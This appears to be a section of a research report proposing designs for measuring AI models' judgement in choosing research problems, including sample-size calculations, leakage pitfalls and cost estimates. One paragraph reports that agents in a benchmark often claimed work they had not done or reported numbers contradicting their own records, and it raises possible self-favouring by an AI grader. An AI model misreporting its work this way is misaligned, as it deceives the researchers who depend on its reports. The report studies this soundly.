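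Reviewers should score the question separately from the paper, because good execution can hide a dull question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had two AI reviewers do this for papers whose questions an agent had chosen. Their average scores for the questions were 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Asking experts to predict the answer before they see the results would more directly test whether a question was worth asking.

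A study can keep answers out of training data by using questions on which nobody has published. That protects only the first round, because the company that runs the model may keep the logs and train on them. The organisers would need either a promise from the company not to do so or new questions for each release.

Waiting longer makes it easier to judge a choice, but the result will then apply to an older model. After three months the organisers can see whether a project worked, and after two years they can see whether anybody built on it. They should fix both dates in advance and use older projects to check how well the early result predicts the later one.

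### What would count against each side

The two sides first have to agree on how large an improvement the transfer view predicts. Suppose they settle on at least five percentage points of accuracy in choosing between research directions, over a period in which METR's time horizon quadruples. The 95% interval for the measured change then has four possible meanings:

| Interval for the change in accuracy | What follows |
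|---|---|
| Entirely below 5 points, but includes zero | Counts against the transfer view |
| Entirely above zero, but includes 5 points or lies above it | Counts against the scoring view |
| Entirely between zero and 5 points | Counts against both, since judgement improved by less than transfer predicts |
| Includes both zero and 5 points | Settles nothing |

A rise in judgement counts against the scoring view only if companies haven't trained their models on such choices. Fine-tuning on past outcomes easily improves this kind of prediction, so companies would have to disclose whether they had done it. The transfer view would have trouble explaining a large gain in judgement at releases where coding barely improved.

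### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the study shows models pairs of research directions and counts how often they choose the better one. To tell a model with accuracy p₁ from a known human level p₀, it needs

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

pairs, at the same 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. For a model at 60% and people at 77%, as on TASTE, that comes to 53. But nobody knows the human level exactly. Baig and colleagues estimated it from 85 pairs, which gives an interval of roughly 68% to 86%. If the study has to estimate both levels, it needs 116 pairs for each.

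| Comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Model at 60%, human level known to be 77% | 53 |
| Model at 60%, people at 77%, both estimated | 116 for each |
| Two models at 60% and 65%, on different pairs | 1,470 for each |
| Two models at 60% and 65%, on the same pairs | about 730 |

Fast improvement is much easier to test for than slow improvement. If someone predicts that models will rise from 60% accuracy to the human level within a year, 116 pairs for each model will usually show whether accuracy has risen. Testing a prediction of slow improvement takes more than ten times as many pairs.

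The last row assumes that the two models' answers have a correlation of 0.5. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that testing two models on the same questions removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both. Asking each question several times also reduces the variance. In Miller's worked example, four answers per question halve it, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For pairs, the repeats should include both orders, since Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

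Related questions have the opposite effect. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one, which takes nine times as many questions to offset. TASTE's pairs are similarly related because they share proposals. When Si and colleagues treated their 181 reviews as independent, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher overall (p = 0.01), but the difference was no longer significant when they counted each of the 43 projects once (p = 0.175).

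Even so, collecting enough expert preferences would be affordable. TASTE used about 90 hours of rating and discussion to produce 92 pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. At TasteVal's expert rate of $119 an hour, 730 pairs would cost about $87,000. The harder problem is that the pairs would still show only what experts prefer, not whether their judgement is right.

### Larger shadow evaluations

Three designs would come closer to measuring strategic judgement than asking experts which proposal they prefer. Each builds on published pilots, but the sizes and costs for the full versions are rough calculations, again at $119 an hour, not figures from the pilots.

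The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues had two questions and no human controls, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. A larger version would give each question to an agent and to an expert who had never worked on it, with the same six days and budget. Other specialists would review both papers and the original paper without knowing which was which. If they accepted half of the experts' papers and a fifth of the agents', about 39 questions would be enough to detect the difference. With 48 hours of work per expert, $3,000 of model use per run and three day-long reviews of each paper, the study would cost about $670,000 before GPU time. Testing each additional model would add about $230,000.

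The original authors could write down in advance what a good answer must contain, as scientists did for *Into the Unknown*. None of that benchmark's 135 papers met every condition. The agents failed an integrity check on 114 of them, most often by claiming work they hadn't done or reporting numbers that contradicted their own records. When every agent fails, the pass rate can't show improvement, so the study should also count how many conditions each paper meets.

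Human graders would also remove the suspicion that an AI judge favoured its own papers. *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra to grade the papers, and Astra was also the agent that passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers. No other agent passed on more than six, though Astra may simply have been more honest.

A shadow evaluation could still mislead because its questions come from projects that worked well enough to become papers. An agent would never be given a project it ought to abandon. The organisers could mix in questions the authors had given up on, and allow agents to report that a question isn't worth pursuing. They could also test problem choice by giving some agents and experts only a general topic.

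### Old choices with known outcomes

A much cheaper design is to have a model whose training data ended several years ago choose among research directions that have since succeeded or failed. Nobody has to wait for results, and samples can be large. Wen and colleagues collected 1,585 test pairs, enough to detect a five-point difference, and Mule and colleagues have 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. But those pairs compare methods for a fixed goal. To test the choice of problem, a study could use old grant applications or lists of open questions, as long as these include the directions that failed. At half an hour per pair, documenting 1,470 pairs would cost about $87,000.

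The main danger is that the model's training data includes material from after its stated cutoff date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates are only a guide. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but when told that its cutoff was November, the model correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November, though it may have guessed. It is safer to treat the model's release date as the limit of its training data.

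A model can also infer an answer from the fact that a question is on the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that she didn't, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. Similarly, if an examiner in 2026 has a definite answer to whether a method will work by 2030, the method has probably already worked. The study should use only questions that could have been resolved either way by the time of the test.

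Web search causes further leaks, even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work either, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

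*TEMPO* (2026) lists other remedies, such as making a model unlearn facts or training it on text in date order, and describes each as partial. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how far leakage has raised a score and to correct for it. A model trained only on old text would avoid most of the problem. But the historical models that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, have at most 13 billion parameters and are too weak to show how a leading model would choose.

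Comparing successive models is harder still, because the newer models' training data includes how the older research directions turned out. Each model would need questions from after its own release, and those might be easier or harder than the last set. One old model could answer every set to help show whether the difficulty had changed, although its knowledge would be more outdated each time. Human experts would already know the outcomes of past research, so the human reference would have to come from records made at the time, such as a funding panel's scores.

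### Assigning computing at random

The most direct test is a trial inside a laboratory. Researchers and a model would each propose projects for the same budget, and a random draw would decide which proposals got computing power. The same staff or agents would carry out all the selected projects. Neither they nor the committee judging the results would know who had proposed each project.

Si and colleagues ran the closest thing to a pilot, though it tested single ideas instead of a laboratory's programme. They gave each researcher three months and paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Pay totalled roughly $123,000, including $50 for each review. Overall scores differed by 0.56 points between the groups, and judging by the significance tests, the standard deviation among projects within a group was about one point. With that much variation, a trial would need about 50 projects in each group to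 detect a 0.56-point difference. At 103 hours per project and $119 an hour, 100 projects would cost $1.2 million in labour, plus computing. Labour would cost far less if agents did the engineering.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related comparison of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Adding a mixed group to this study would show whether people still improve on the model's choices. A mixed group may also be the only realistic human group, because few researchers at an AI company now work without AI.

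The trial could also test decisions to stop projects. Halfway through, the researchers and the model would each name the projects they would drop. The laboratory would continue a random sample of these, because otherwise nobody could find out whether dropping them was right.

A trial with a deadline favours safe projects. A model that always proposed small improvements to existing methods could win after six months but leave the laboratory with nothing new after three years. Dropouts could also distort the result. In the pilot, 23 of the 66 people dropped out, mostly for personal reasons, but in a longer trial people might be quicker to leave projects they thought were bad. A company could also withhold an unwelcome result unless it had registered the trial publicly.

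| Design | Rough cost | Delay | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded shadow evaluation, 39 questions | $670,000, plus GPU time | Three to six months | The questions come from projects that worked |
| Old choices, 1,470 pairs | $87,000, plus model use | Weeks for old models, a year or two for new ones | The model knows or infers the outcome |
| Randomised trial, 100 projects | $1.2 million in labour, plus computing | One to two years | Safe projects look best at the deadline |

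The trial is the best test of whether models match people at choosing problems, but it is too slow to repeat for every new model. Recording each model's choices on release and scoring them a year later would be a better way to track whether judgement is improving.

### What laboratories could record now

Companies could collect some of this evidence without running a trial. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Several, such as the number of researchers and the share of spending that goes to computing, would show how much work AI has taken over but not who chose the projects.

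The most relevant measure for strategic judgement is a survey in which a company's staff report what part AI played in each high-stakes decision, for instance about research priorities or a large training run. Chan and colleagues count this among the easiest measures to start with, and suggest that governments collect the answers confidentially. They also suggest tracking how researchers divide their time, and keeping lists of the actions AI may take without a person's approval.

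People may defer to AI for convenience, so a growing role for it in these decisions would not show that its advice was good. To test the advice, a company could have a model and the responsible researchers separately record their choices before each decision, then compare those choices with the results a year later. When they disagreed, the company would usually follow its researchers, so it would have to fund a few of the rejected choices, picked at random, to see how the model's choices turn out.
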